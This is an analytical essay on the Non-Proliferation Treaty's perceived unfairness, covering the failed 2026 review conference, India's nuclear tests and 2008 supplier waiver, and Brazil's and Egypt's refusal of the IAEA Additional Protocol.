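The eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the United Nations. He circulated a first draft on 6 May, unusually early, to give governments time to bargain over it. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, counted 91 operative paragraphs, far fewer than in the draft that failed in 2022. Viet later invited delegates to comment on a revised text from start to finish. After two full sessions they had not finished discussing the preamble, and he moved the negotiations behind closed doors.

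The first draft ran to 13 pages and the fifth and last to eight, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The page count alone proves little, because Viet wanted a short text and cut long lists of conventions and initiatives, but the disarmament passages lost much more than lists.

Comparing the first and final drafts, the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists among the removed or weakened passages:

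- references to the urgency of disarmament
- criticism of states for modernising and expanding their arsenals
- language on a successor to New START
- language on refraining from the first use of nuclear weapons
- stronger wording on binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons
- the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons

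The last item concerned the meaning of the 1995 bargain. Non-nuclear states had made the treaty permanent, but many had not meant to make its two classes of states permanent. Removing the sentence left the draft without an explicit statement of this. The removal changed no legal duty, particularly as the conference never adopted the draft, but it showed the non-nuclear states how little the nuclear powers were prepared to reaffirm.

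Kimball reports that the five nuclear-weapon states removed the call to begin disarmament negotiations and then would not accept even "urgent" discussions. The final draft asked for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms-control talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that this was weaker than Article VI. Mexico, whose ambassador had proposed the original article in 1967, objected that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states are not disarmament measures.

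Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from the conference, say the five worked together to remove specific commitments. In the Arms Control Association's statement, Kimball also accused them of using "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against non-nuclear states. He gave no example there, and his organisation campaigns for arms control, so the claim of intimidation needs more support than the claim about removing commitments. *UN Conference President*, a notice from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security for a talk by the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson, mentions reports that some nuclear-armed states and their allies pressed others to retract statements.

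The five did not all want the same deletions. The United States considered the old framework of bilateral talks with Russia outdated, and the penultimate draft dropped New START altogether. Russia opposed the phrase "total elimination" and, in Rauf's account, preferred the vaguer "ultimate and complete elimination". China has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so it had no obvious reason to want the passage on first use removed. The five seem to have cooperated largely by not defending commitments that one of the others disliked.

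Despite American opposition, the non-nuclear states kept language on the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test-ban treaty. They also nearly obtained a new way to question the five nuclear-weapon states about their conduct. The penultimate draft would have given each of the five its own session at review conferences, with other governments submitting questions beforehand (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). The final draft limited these sessions to the next review cycle and made them private.

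On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Japan agreed, but China and Russia objected to adopting one part of the package without the rest. Chatham House says Iran also blocked a separate decision. The non-nuclear states therefore lost even this modest gain.

### Nuclear sharing

Another deleted paragraph concerned American nuclear weapons in Europe. Rauf puts their number at roughly 100 bombs, stationed in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In a war, pilots from some of these allies could deliver them. Iran and many non-aligned states say this arrangement breaches the treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons to non-nuclear states.

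NATO governments answer that the arrangements are older than the treaty and that the United States keeps control of the bombs in peacetime. They add that American protection gives allies less reason to build their own weapons. Critics consider the legal argument weak, because allied pilots train for a war in which they could be given control of the bombs. In 1995, for the first time, non-aligned states formally questioned whether some nuclear powers had fully complied with Article I.

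The penultimate draft in 2026 mentioned only that nuclear sharing was under discussion, and even that was later removed. The dispute adds to the wider charge of a double standard, but it concerns who may host and deliver nuclear weapons, which is a separate issue from the size of arsenals. The United States could withdraw every bomb from Europe without reducing its arsenal, or cut its arsenal heavily without withdrawing any of those bombs.

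### Who should disarm first

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state in the American delegation, said that all five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, had responsibilities under Article VI and that the United States had therefore proposed talks among them. He criticised China's growing arsenal and accused it of a secret nuclear test in 2020. Britain and France joined the United States in encouraging talks among the five on transparency and reducing risks.

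China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, rejected the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. He cited the trillions of dollars the United States was investing in new nuclear forces. China said it supported the test-ban treaty and honoured its own moratorium, and it denies the American accusation. China and Russia said they regretted that the United States had not taken up talks on a successor to New START. Russia had offered to respect New START's limits for another year.

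Both governments have a case. American and Russian stockpiles are far larger than China's, so it is reasonable to expect the United States and Russia to move first. But the United States would find it hard to accept lower limits indefinitely while China builds without limits. Article VI binds both governments and supports neither side's refusal to start. Kimball suspects that the American offer was too vague to produce results, and that talks among five states with such different forces might become another reason for delay.

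### The paragraph on Iran

The immediate dispute at the end of the conference was about Iran. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and many governments, including several Western ones, wanted the document to express concern. The United States made this its priority, and on the first day it led objections to Iran's appointment as one of the conference's vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role.

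Iran had its own grievance, because Israel and the United States had struck its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025. Further attacks followed between February and April 2026. Rauf says the attacks caused the agency to lose track of nuclear material in Iran, which made it harder to establish the facts in the compliance dispute. Iran could cite the 1995 principles, in which the parties said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities jeopardised safety and raised serious questions under international law.

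Early drafts discussed both Iran's conduct and the attacks on it. The final draft replaced this with a single paragraph in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. That paragraph called for compliance with safeguards and ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". A separate passage still dealt with attacks on nuclear facilities in general. The document would thus have named only Iran as a proliferation concern, without condemning the attacks on its sites.

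Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, but only while it remains a party to the treaty. The word "never" in the sentence about Iran could suggest a duty that would survive withdrawal, and no other state would have accepted such a sentence about itself. Tehran may have cared more about the public rebuke than about this legal point.

American diplomats insisted on naming Iran. Iranian diplomats refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward for adoption. He said he wanted to remain neutral. If he had put it forward, one side would have had to object in public, and Elbahtimy notes that the wording would have determined which side.

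The United States said in its closing statement that it had been ready to accept the final draft. Its delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties "hostage", refusing access to inspectors and enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons and were using the conference to distort the facts. He said 168 students had died in their classrooms on 28 February, when the second war began. He also said that the United States, Britain and France had committed a "manifest violation" of their obligations by failing to eliminate their arsenals.

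Iran used Article VI in its defence, but its objection to the paragraph did not depend on that article. Faster disarmament would not have made Iran accept a rebuke after its enemies had bombed its facilities, though it might have reduced other non-nuclear states' sympathy for Iran.

The parties had worked around a similar quarrel in 1985, when they were divided over Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor and alleged Iraqi attacks on an unfinished Iranian power plant. They attached statements by Iran and Iraq to the final document and adopted the rest. Non-aligned states also agreed not to force votes on a testing moratorium and a nuclear freeze. Chatham House credits the conference's success to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear arsenals were then close to their peak, so slow disarmament need not prevent agreement, provided that the main powers want one.

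### How much of the failure was due to Article VI

Sethi and Samudra (2026) write in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that people "quickly pinned" the failure on the single paragraph about Iran. Viet called that paragraph "a very important reason" but said there were difficulties elsewhere. Chatham House regards the conflict over Iran as the primary cause but thinks something else might have blocked the document. South Korea was unhappy that a paragraph on North Korea had disappeared, and European governments had lost a reference to the safety of the Zaporizhzhia plant. These other obstacles also mostly concerned regional conflicts.

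There is no sign in the accounts of the final day that a non-nuclear state was about to block the text over disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) that works for nuclear disarmament, complained afterwards that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility, while many non-nuclear states had shown a good deal. Canada, an American ally, asked the nuclear powers to keep their word. These governments were dissatisfied, but on the available evidence they would probably have accepted the text if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute.

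Article VI may still have contributed indirectly to the draft's failure. A conference president can put pressure on a lone objector by proposing a draft that nearly everyone else wants. By the last day, according to Elbahtimy, many traditional supporters of the treaty did not care whether this draft passed. Stronger disarmament commitments would have given them more reason to fight for it and made blocking it more politically damaging. This reasonably explains why nobody tried harder to save the draft, but linking Article VI to the failure also requires a guess about how Washington and Tehran would have responded to pressure during a war.

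The failure is also weak evidence that slow disarmament has damaged the treaty's legitimacy, because no non-nuclear state appears to have withheld cooperation in protest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that every party's legal obligations remained in force, but she told the nuclear powers they were wrong to assume that others would keep observing nonproliferation if disarmament was neglected. Elbahtimy likewise rejects the view that the treaty can do without agreed documents, because he thinks its authority depends on governments continuing to put effort into it. Evidence of any such loss of support would have to come from what states do outside the review conferences.

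## India's refusal to join and its later exemption

India is the most prominent state to have stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty while calling it unfair. It refused to sign in 1968, tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, and in 2008 won an exemption that let it import reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons. Its absence is certainly a loss of cooperation, but it is harder to establish how much of that loss unfairness caused. The exemption later created a new grievance among countries that had joined.

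Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament that India was refusing to join out of "enlightened self-interest" and "considerations of national security", according to *The systemic bases of India's challenge to the global nuclear order* (Paul, 1998). In the same statement, she objected that the nuclear powers insisted on making more weapons while asking other countries to renounce them even for self-defence. India was mainly worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. Gandhi's predecessor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had asked the major powers for a nuclear guarantee. When they gave none, he approved work on a nuclear explosive for supposedly peaceful uses. The treaty's 1967 cut-off date then gave China the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state and denied it to India.

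In 1968 the nuclear powers had not yet had time to break their promise to disarm, so slow disarmament cannot explain this refusal. If unfairness was the cause, it lay in the treaty's division of states into two classes. India might have signed a treaty that included the halt to weapons manufacture it had proposed. But China would still have kept its existing bombs, and a firm guarantee against China might have persuaded India to accept unequal rules. Some influential Indians also wanted the capability to build nuclear weapons whatever the treaty offered. In *India and the NPT*, Weiss (2010) recounts that Homi Bhabha, who founded the nuclear programme, told a colleague that India should prove itself first and then "talk of Gandhi, non-violence and a world without nuclear weapons". Doubts about the treaty's legitimacy therefore explain only part of India's refusal, and nobody can say how large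 a part.

India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, and India had promised both countries to use their exports peacefully. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Raja Ramanna, one of the bomb's designers, conceded in 1997 that it "was not all that peaceful".

In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear trade. A 1978 American law ended nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities (full-scope safeguards), and the suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992. India would not open its weapons plants, so it lost most of its access to foreign nuclear technology. It had planned to generate 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980 but was producing only 1,800 in 1998,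 although cost overruns and technical failures also contributed to the shortfall.

On 11 and 13 May 1998 India announced five more tests, and this time it called itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan tested its own devices two weeks later.

### Singh's case for the tests

Jaswant Singh, the prime minister's senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs, defended the tests that autumn in the American journal Foreign Affairs. Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, combines a complaint about fairness with an account of India's security. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

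1. The security interests of all nations are equal and legitimate.
2. The world must therefore either abolish nuclear weapons everywhere or allow every nation equal security, including by nuclear means.
3. The five nuclear powers have refused to abolish theirs, and the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 made their possession legitimate and permanent.
4. India lies between two nuclear-armed neighbours that cooperate with each other, and no ally protects it with nuclear weapons.
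5. India may therefore arm itself openly.

The argument is strongest as a reply to India's critics. Singh asks why deterrence wouldn't work in India if it keeps Western countries safe. A government that relies on nuclear weapons, and plans to keep relying on them, can't easily reply that they are useless or immoral. It could say that each new nuclear state makes war or accident more likely, but that is a reason to limit the number of nuclear states to five (or eight) and doesn't explain why those particular states should have the weapons.

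The third step is weaker. Singh was right that the extension did not depend on progress towards disarmament, but it left Article VI in force. Many non-nuclear states shared his suspicion, yet they concluded they should press the five nuclear-weapon states harder, and none of them tested a bomb. As a non-party, India had the same legal freedom after the extension as before.

Moving from equal security to a right to arm is also a problem, because the principle, applied consistently, would let any country build nuclear weapons until the five gave theirs up. Singh could reply that few countries have neighbours like India's, which is why he needs the fourth step. But then his argument depends mostly on the threat from China and Pakistan. A country facing that kind of threat might want the bomb even under an equal treaty, and a safe country would have much less reason to build one, even if it had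 the same complaint about inequality.

As recently as June 1995, a month after the NPT was extended, India told the International Court of Justice that international law could not permit anyone to manufacture nuclear weapons "under any circumstances", although it already had a secret arsenal. Singh still called for universal disarmament in 1998, but one section of his essay is headed "Join the Club", and in practice India's first aim after the tests was to gain acceptance as a nuclear power.

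### Checking the argument against the dates

Most of India's important decisions to arm came before the treaty was extended, which is evidence against the claim that the extension caused them. The chronology below draws on Paul, on Weiss, and on Kampani's *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (1998), which uses details that Indian officials and scientists released after the tests.

| Date | Event |
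|---|---|
| 1974 | India tests a device and soon begins making plutonium cores for more |
| 1988 | Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposes worldwide nuclear disarmament by 2010; he also authorises usable weapons |
| 1990 | India has a small secret arsenal |
| May 1995 | The NPT's parties extend it indefinitely |
| December 1995 | A Congress party government prepares a test, then calls it off under American pressure |
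| 1996 | Atal Behari Vajpayee orders tests but loses office after 13 days; India later rejects the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
| 1996–98 | Two more governments keep the tests ready but do not hold them |
| May 1998 | Vajpayee, back in office for less than two months, carries them out |

India's arsenal predates the treaty's extension by about five years, so the extension can't have caused it. The nuclear powers' earlier conduct might have contributed, since Paul says that Gandhi authorised the weapons after his disarmament plan had failed and Pakistan had made progress towards a bomb. If the five powers had accepted his timetable, he might have held back. But they would have had to agree to abolish their arsenals within 22 years, and India would still have had to trust Pakistan to stop.

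The extension is more likely to have influenced the decision to test. The next known preparations came only seven months later, and Indian officials repeatedly cited the extension. For years India had kept its nuclear option open while campaigning for disarmament. Once the treaty became permanent, many Indian strategists saw the campaign as hopeless and lost one of their reasons for restraint.

But the test-ban talks better explain why India hurried to test. The permanent treaty would have been just as unfair in 2008 as in 1998, so resentment of it gave India no reason to act quickly. A test ban did, because Indian scientists had new warhead designs they had never exploded. The draft ban also required 44 states with nuclear reactors, including India, to ratify it before it could enter into force, so Indian officials expected heavy pressure to sign. They could call the ban unfair too, since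 the five nuclear-weapon states had already carried out some 2,000 tests and could continue with laboratory experiments. But a country that wanted to prove its weapons would have hurried to test even before a fair ban.

### China, status and party politics

Vajpayee's own explanation, in a letter to President Clinton, cited the unsettled border with China and China's secret help for Pakistan's nuclear programme. American intelligence sources believed that China had given Pakistan a bomb design and helped it to run its enrichment plant. In the 1990s Chinese companies also supplied magnets for Pakistan's centrifuges. On 6 April 1998 Pakistan tested a missile that could reach most major Indian cities, and Vajpayee's government ordered the nuclear tests four days later.

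Kampani doubts that security was the reason for testing. Relations with China had been improving, and India had felt able to withdraw some of its mountain divisions. The Pakistani missile could not have prompted the decision, since Vajpayee had given the same order in 1996. After the tests, Indian diplomats put more effort into winning recognition as a nuclear power than into arms-control talks with China or Pakistan. These points are persuasive about the 1998 tests, but they do not undermine the security explanation for the secret arsenal, which Kampani himself describes as a hedge against nuclear threats in the region.

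His own explanation is domestic politics. Vajpayee's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, led a coalition of 13 parties and was 70 seats short of a majority. Its religious programme risked breaking up the coalition, whereas the bomb was popular. In polls taken straight after the tests, more than 90 per cent of Indians approved of them. Nuclear and defence scientists with a poor record on power stations and tanks also stood to gain money and prestige. The BJP's predecessor had called for an Indian bomb since the early 1960s, before the NPT existed, so the treaty's unfairness cannot have been the original motive of the party that ordered the tests.

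Paul replies that party politics explains only the timing. Governments of several parties had kept a test ready since 1988, and the BJP could not have prepared one from nothing in seven weeks. He thinks the underlying motive was status, because India saw itself as a rising great power and the NPT had no procedure for admitting one. In his view, India's talk of equality and disarmament "masks" this concern with status. He points out that Israel signed the test-ban treaty and Pakistan offered to sign if India did, while India objected to the whole arrangement.

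It is hard to tell whether a government wants status or fairness, because one that resents its low rank will naturally describe the ranking as unjust. But the two motives require different remedies. Recognising India as the sixth nuclear power under the treaty would satisfy a wish for status but leave the treaty as unequal as before for everyone else.

Strobe Talbott, then the American deputy secretary of state, met Singh fourteen times over the following two and a half years. In Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004), he recalls that the Indians saw the issue as one of "sovereignty, security, and equity", while Washington feared that other countries would copy India. Talbott offered better relations in return for limits on India's arsenal. India's strategy was to wait until the United States tired of objecting, and Talbott admits that Singh came closer to his goal than Talbott did to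 his.

The evidence suggests that India decided to build nuclear weapons mostly because it feared China and Pakistan, and decided to test them in 1998 mostly because a test ban was approaching and the BJP had won the election. The double-standard charge helped Indian leaders justify both decisions and probably weakened the case for restraint after 1995, but it does not appear to have been the main cause of either decision.

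### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to pursue full cooperation on civil nuclear energy. India would separate its civil and military nuclear plants and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. The United States would change its own law and persuade the suppliers' group to lift the 1992 condition. Congress passed the necessary act in December 2006, and the IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008.

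The suppliers' group had 45 members and decided by consensus, so any of them could have stopped the deal. More than a dozen, including China and Japan, at first tried to block it, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US India nuclear agreement approved by 45 nation group*. Six smaller Western countries wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, and wanted a ban on selling it the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, but gave way on 6 September after the United States pressed them and India restated its moratorium on tests. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that one diplomat told Reuters the decision met with "complete silence". Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

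The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver, which the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/734* (2008), allows members to export to India's safeguarded civil plants. It rests on Indian commitments, including an Additional Protocol for those plants, tighter export controls and the moratorium on nuclear testing. If a member thinks India has broken them, the group must meet to discuss it. But the group acts by consensus, so one member could block any penalty. American law was stricter and would normally end American exports after a test. Squassoni (2008) noted in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that other countries could then continue selling.

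### A grievance for those who had joined

After 2008 a non-nuclear party could complain that India had gained the main commercial benefit of the treaty without accepting its central duty.

| | Non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT | India after the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Gives them up | Keeps them |
| Inspections | All peaceful nuclear material | Civil plants that India chooses to list |
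| Nuclear tests | None, since it may not have a device | A voluntary moratorium |
| Civil nuclear imports | Eligible | Eligible |

Weiss quotes a 2007 Times of India editorial that similarly said the deal was important because someone had decided to "let India have its cake and eat it too".

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a disarmament group, said in a statement that the waiver violated the NPT's rules. This is doubtful given the treaty's text. The waiver preserves the safeguards that Article III requires, which cover the exported material and the plants that use it but not the buyer's other facilities. The better objection is that the waiver departed from the 1995 principle on full-scope safeguards, which exporters had offered, among other things, when they asked other states to make the treaty permanent.

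Article I is a harder case, because it bans helping non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear weapons, and India still counts as such a state under the treaty. Imported fuel for power stations lets India save its own scarce uranium for bombs. Nobody has settled whether the article covers help this indirect.

The Bush administration argued that the old policy had failed. India had built its arsenal despite three decades of restrictions and was not going to dismantle it, so inspecting some of its nuclear plants was better than inspecting almost none. India had never joined the NPT and so had never broken it, and unlike Pakistan it had no record of selling bomb technology abroad. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, called the waiver a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework".

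This defence is reasonable about India, though Weiss answers that the agreement did nothing to cap the country's arsenal, since India may test when it likes, decides which future plants to open to inspection, and keeps its breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium, closed to inspectors. The defence is weaker as a message to other countries. Brazil and Argentina had kept a nuclear option for two decades before they gave it up and joined the treaty, and nobody offered them these terms. However, both were members of the suppliers' group and did not block the waiver.

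### Measuring the damage

The waiver did its clearest damage to the export rule. In 2008 Australia and Japan still refused to supply countries without full-scope safeguards, but both later signed nuclear agreements with India. The suppliers repaired some of the damage in 2011, when they barred exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT.

Critics often cite China's reactor sales to Pakistan as another harm done by the waiver. After it was granted, China agreed to build more reactors for Pakistan, which, like India, is outside the treaty and refuses full inspections. The United States was poorly placed to object. But China had been building reactors there since the 1990s, and it justified the new ones by an agreement that predated its 2004 entry into the suppliers' group, not by India's exemption. China would probably have made the sales without the waiver,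 though against somewhat stronger diplomatic opposition.

China has since turned the double-standard charge against India. When India applied for full membership of the suppliers' group in 2016, the Chinese negotiator Wang Qun said that applicants must have signed the NPT and called this rule a "pillar", according to VnExpress International's *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*. In 2019 Beijing again opposed double standards in enforcing the treaty, and Business Standard's *China opposes 'double standard' in enforcing NPT* (2019) took the remark as aimed at India. China supports Pakistan's application, according to the same report. India remains outside the group, so China's opposition has an effect, but rivalry with India explains that opposition at least as well as a commitment to equal rules does.

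India still makes its old complaint. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reports that at the United Nations in October 2026, India's delegate described India as a "responsible nuclear weapon state" and called for disarmament that is "universal, non-discriminatory, and verifiable".

No party left the NPT over the waiver. Leaving would have harmed a non-nuclear state far more than the waiver did, and would have alarmed its neighbours. A state that felt cheated could instead refuse the nuclear powers' next request, with less harm to itself. In those years they were asking non-nuclear parties to accept an Additional Protocol covering their whole nuclear programmes, while India had promised to accept one only for its civil plants.

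## Brazil, Egypt and the refusal of stricter inspections

The Additional Protocol is a good place to look for effects of the treaty's perceived unfairness, because a state can refuse it without breaking any rule. Brazil and Egypt have refused it since it became available in 1997. Brazil cites the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, and Egypt cites Israel's refusal to join the treaty.

### What the protocol adds

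Under ordinary safeguards, IAEA inspectors check the material that a state declares, much as auditors check a company's accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency learned that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. Checking the declared material more carefully would not have exposed that programme.

The agency's board approved a model protocol in May 1997 to deal with this problem. *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (Hibbs) describes its two main features as a longer declaration and wider access. The state must report activities that could contribute to a weapons programme even if they involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors may also visit undeclared locations to check that the state is hiding nothing, though they still cannot go wherever they like.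 Each state negotiates its own protocol with the agency.

The Model Additional Protocol was meant for non-nuclear-weapon states, many of which criticised it heavily during the negotiations. In 1998 the United States agreed to conclude a protocol of its own as a sign of goodwill, but opposition in Congress and weak support within the Bush administration delayed it until January 2009. The American protocol has a national-security exclusion that lets the United States keep inspectors away from sensitive material and locations. The Bush administration also told the IAEA that inspections in the United States would be used to improve safeguards elsewhere, not to account for American nuclear material. The other four nuclear-weapon states have protocols with similar restrictions, and in practice the IAEA inspects any of the five only when it can learn something useful for its work in other countries.

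There is a sensible reason for this difference. The protocol exists to detect secret bomb programmes, and the treaty allows the five to have bombs, so inspecting all their reactors would use up a small agency's budget without catching anyone. But inspections could have another purpose. In its *Working Paper Presented by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties* (2010), the Non-Aligned Movement asked the five to put all their nuclear facilities under full safeguards. This would stop them from diverting more civil material to weapons and give inspectors the baseline figures they would need to verify disarmament later. Whether such inspections are a waste of money therefore depends on whether one expects the five to give up their arsenals.

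### Why the 2010 conference only "encourages" it

Lindborg (2010) reports in *Keeping the “Non” in the Non-Nuclear Weapon States* that before the 2010 review conference, the European Union proposed making the right to peaceful nuclear energy conditional on a protocol. Other governments wanted the conference to declare the protocol an essential part of safeguards, or a legal obligation. The conference did neither, and its action plan "encourages" states to bring protocols into force as soon as possible.

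The Non-Aligned Movement objected mainly on legal grounds. Article III obliges non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, and they had done so. The movement saw the protocol as a voluntary way of building confidence and did not want such measures "turned into legal safeguards obligations". It also said that exporters should not place further restrictions on countries that already had ordinary safeguards. A government could hold this view even if the five nuclear-weapon states were disarming quickly.

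Maged Abdelaziz, the Egyptian ambassador who chaired the movement that year, went further than refusing new duties until the nuclear powers disarm. He said non-nuclear states would not accept having to take on more obligations "each time there is progress in disarmament". In his view, they had already done their part by giving up nuclear weapons and owed nothing more in return for disarmament. If many governments agree with him, faster disarmament might improve the mood at conferences without leading to many more protocols.

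Not all members of the movement act on its objections. According to Hiroshima for Peace, South Africa has had a protocol since 2002 and wants every state to adopt one, as long as this stays voluntary. The unsuccessful draft from the 2022 review conference likewise called a protocol the "sovereign decision" of each state. The EU now describes the protocol as part of the "current verification standard", but non-nuclear states are still not legally required to accept it.

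### Brazil's condition

Brazil made the most explicit link between disarmament and inspections in its *National Strategy of Defense* (2008). In a passage quoted in NTI's *Brazil's New Defense Strategy*, the government refused any additions to the NPT that would widen the treaty's restrictions "without the nuclear powers having made any progress" on their own disarmament. Brazil took a similar position in its report to the 2015 review conference (United Nations, 2015), arguing that governments should consider stricter verification in light of the nuclear powers' obligations and that states which had already renounced nuclear weapons should not face extra burdens.

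The complaint has some substance. Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998, and its government cited the stronger review process agreed in 1995 as one reason in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Brazil therefore joined partly because of a package that included disarmament promises, which the nuclear powers then largely failed to keep.

But Brazil also has a naval reactor to protect. Its navy has worked for decades on a nuclear-powered submarine and developed the centrifuges that enrich the country's uranium. According to NTI, a protocol would give inspectors greater access to the naval enrichment programme. Hibbs traces the opposition to the defence ministry, especially the armed forces, rather than to the diplomats who usually argue about Article VI. He reports that some officers privately favoured keeping a nuclear weapons option, although the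 foreign ministry denied any such ambition. Brazil may also have feared an embarrassing negotiation over its old nuclear waste, since a protocol would allow the agency to ask about it.

Brazil also had a commercial motive. In a leaked cable, the US Embassy in Brasília (2009) recorded a conversation with Santiago Mourão, a Brazilian foreign ministry official. He expected Brazil to expand its enrichment and reprocessing and become a major supplier of nuclear fuel, and he said it would oppose a universal requirement for protocols unless it obtained some exemption. The cable is an American diplomat's summary of his remarks, but it fits Brazil's later conduct. A country with its own centrifuge design has reason to limit what foreigners see of it, regardless of how many warheads the United States has.

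New START partly tested Brazil's condition soon after the government published it. The treaty took effect in 2011 and lowered the ceiling on deployed warheads, which seems to count as "any progress" if the phrase is read literally. The United States held talks with Brazil about a protocol in early 2012, as it had in 2008, but neither round produced one. Brazil could fairly reply that the United States and Russia were keeping thousands of warheads in reserve and had no plan to eliminate them. But by that standard, no reduction the nuclear powers were likely to make would have satisfied the condition. The navy's interests seem sufficient to explain the refusal, and the disarmament argument probably made it easier to defend abroad.

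Argentina has no protocol either, but it rarely argues the point. Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), and they coordinate their policy on protocols. Hibbs thinks Argentina might accept a protocol on its merits but will not do so without Brazil. Argentina's refusal therefore results mainly from Brazil's, and the two are not independent protests.

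### The suppliers make room for Brazil

In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted new rules for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, the same rules that exclude countries outside the NPT. Many members had wanted to require every buyer to have an Additional Protocol. Brazil belongs to the group, so it could block the rules. After seven years of negotiation, members agreed to also allow exports to a country without a protocol if it has "appropriate" safeguards, including a regional arrangement such as ABACC.

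Brazil's foreign ministry took this to mean that the group had begun to recognise the ABACC arrangement as an alternative to a protocol. Officials from some other member states disagreed, but conceded to Hibbs that the group was being vague on the issue to get Brazil's consent to rules that were otherwise stricter.

ABACC gives Brazil a better case than a state that simply turns inspectors away, since Argentine inspectors have good reason to watch a neighbour and former nuclear rival closely. But the joint agency checks declared material, much as the IAEA does under ordinary safeguards, while the protocol is meant to find what a state has not declared. The suppliers let one member's refusal weaken a condition they had meant to apply to everyone. This does real harm, though how much depends on how many countries besides Argentina and Brazil could ever use the exception.

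### The Australian submarines

Brazil can now cite Australia as well. In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence partnership through which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium that could be used in a bomb, so Australia will possess such material without being a nuclear-weapon state. The NPT allows this because it bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear engines for warships. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state that has made an arrangement with the IAEA can even withdraw material from ordinary inspection while using it for naval propulsion. The agency was still consulting states with naval reactor plans about these arrangements in 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

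A Brazilian diplomat could reasonably ask why the United States presses Brazil for closer inspections of a submarine programme designed for low-enriched fuel while supplying an ally with bomb-grade uranium. This looks like an exception for a friend, although Brazil can use the same provision for its own submarine.

Australia, unlike Brazil, has a protocol in force, and was the first country to bring one into force, in December 1997. It will receive its reactors sealed, with the fuel already inside, and has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To make a bomb, it would have to open a reactor and process the fuel in a plant it does not have, and the protocol helps the IAEA check that no such plant exists. Brazil makes its own fuel, so inspectors have more to check there, and without a protocol they have less authority to check it. The comparison gives Brazil a good complaint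 about American favouritism but a weak argument against the protocol. It also comes too late to explain Brazil's policy, which was already more than a decade old by 2021.

### Egypt and Israel

Egypt says it will not accept an Additional Protocol until Israel joins the NPT, which would require Israel to give up its nuclear weapons. Hibbs observes that this amounts to an indefinite refusal. American and Russian disarmament would not meet the condition, because Israel never joined the treaty and has no obligations under Article VI. Egypt's better argument is that the sponsors of the 1995 Middle East resolution have not fulfilled it.

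The IAEA also has reason to want more access in Egypt, where it found discrepancies between 2004 and 2006 suggesting that the country might have processed nuclear material without declaring it. Because Egypt has no additional protocol in force, the agency cannot settle the question unless Egypt grants it access. Egypt may be refusing the protocol to hide a weapons programme, though the discrepancies do not prove that one exists, or it may simply want to keep one of its few means of putting pressure on Israel and the United States. Egypt would still have either motive if the superpowers made large cuts to their arsenals.

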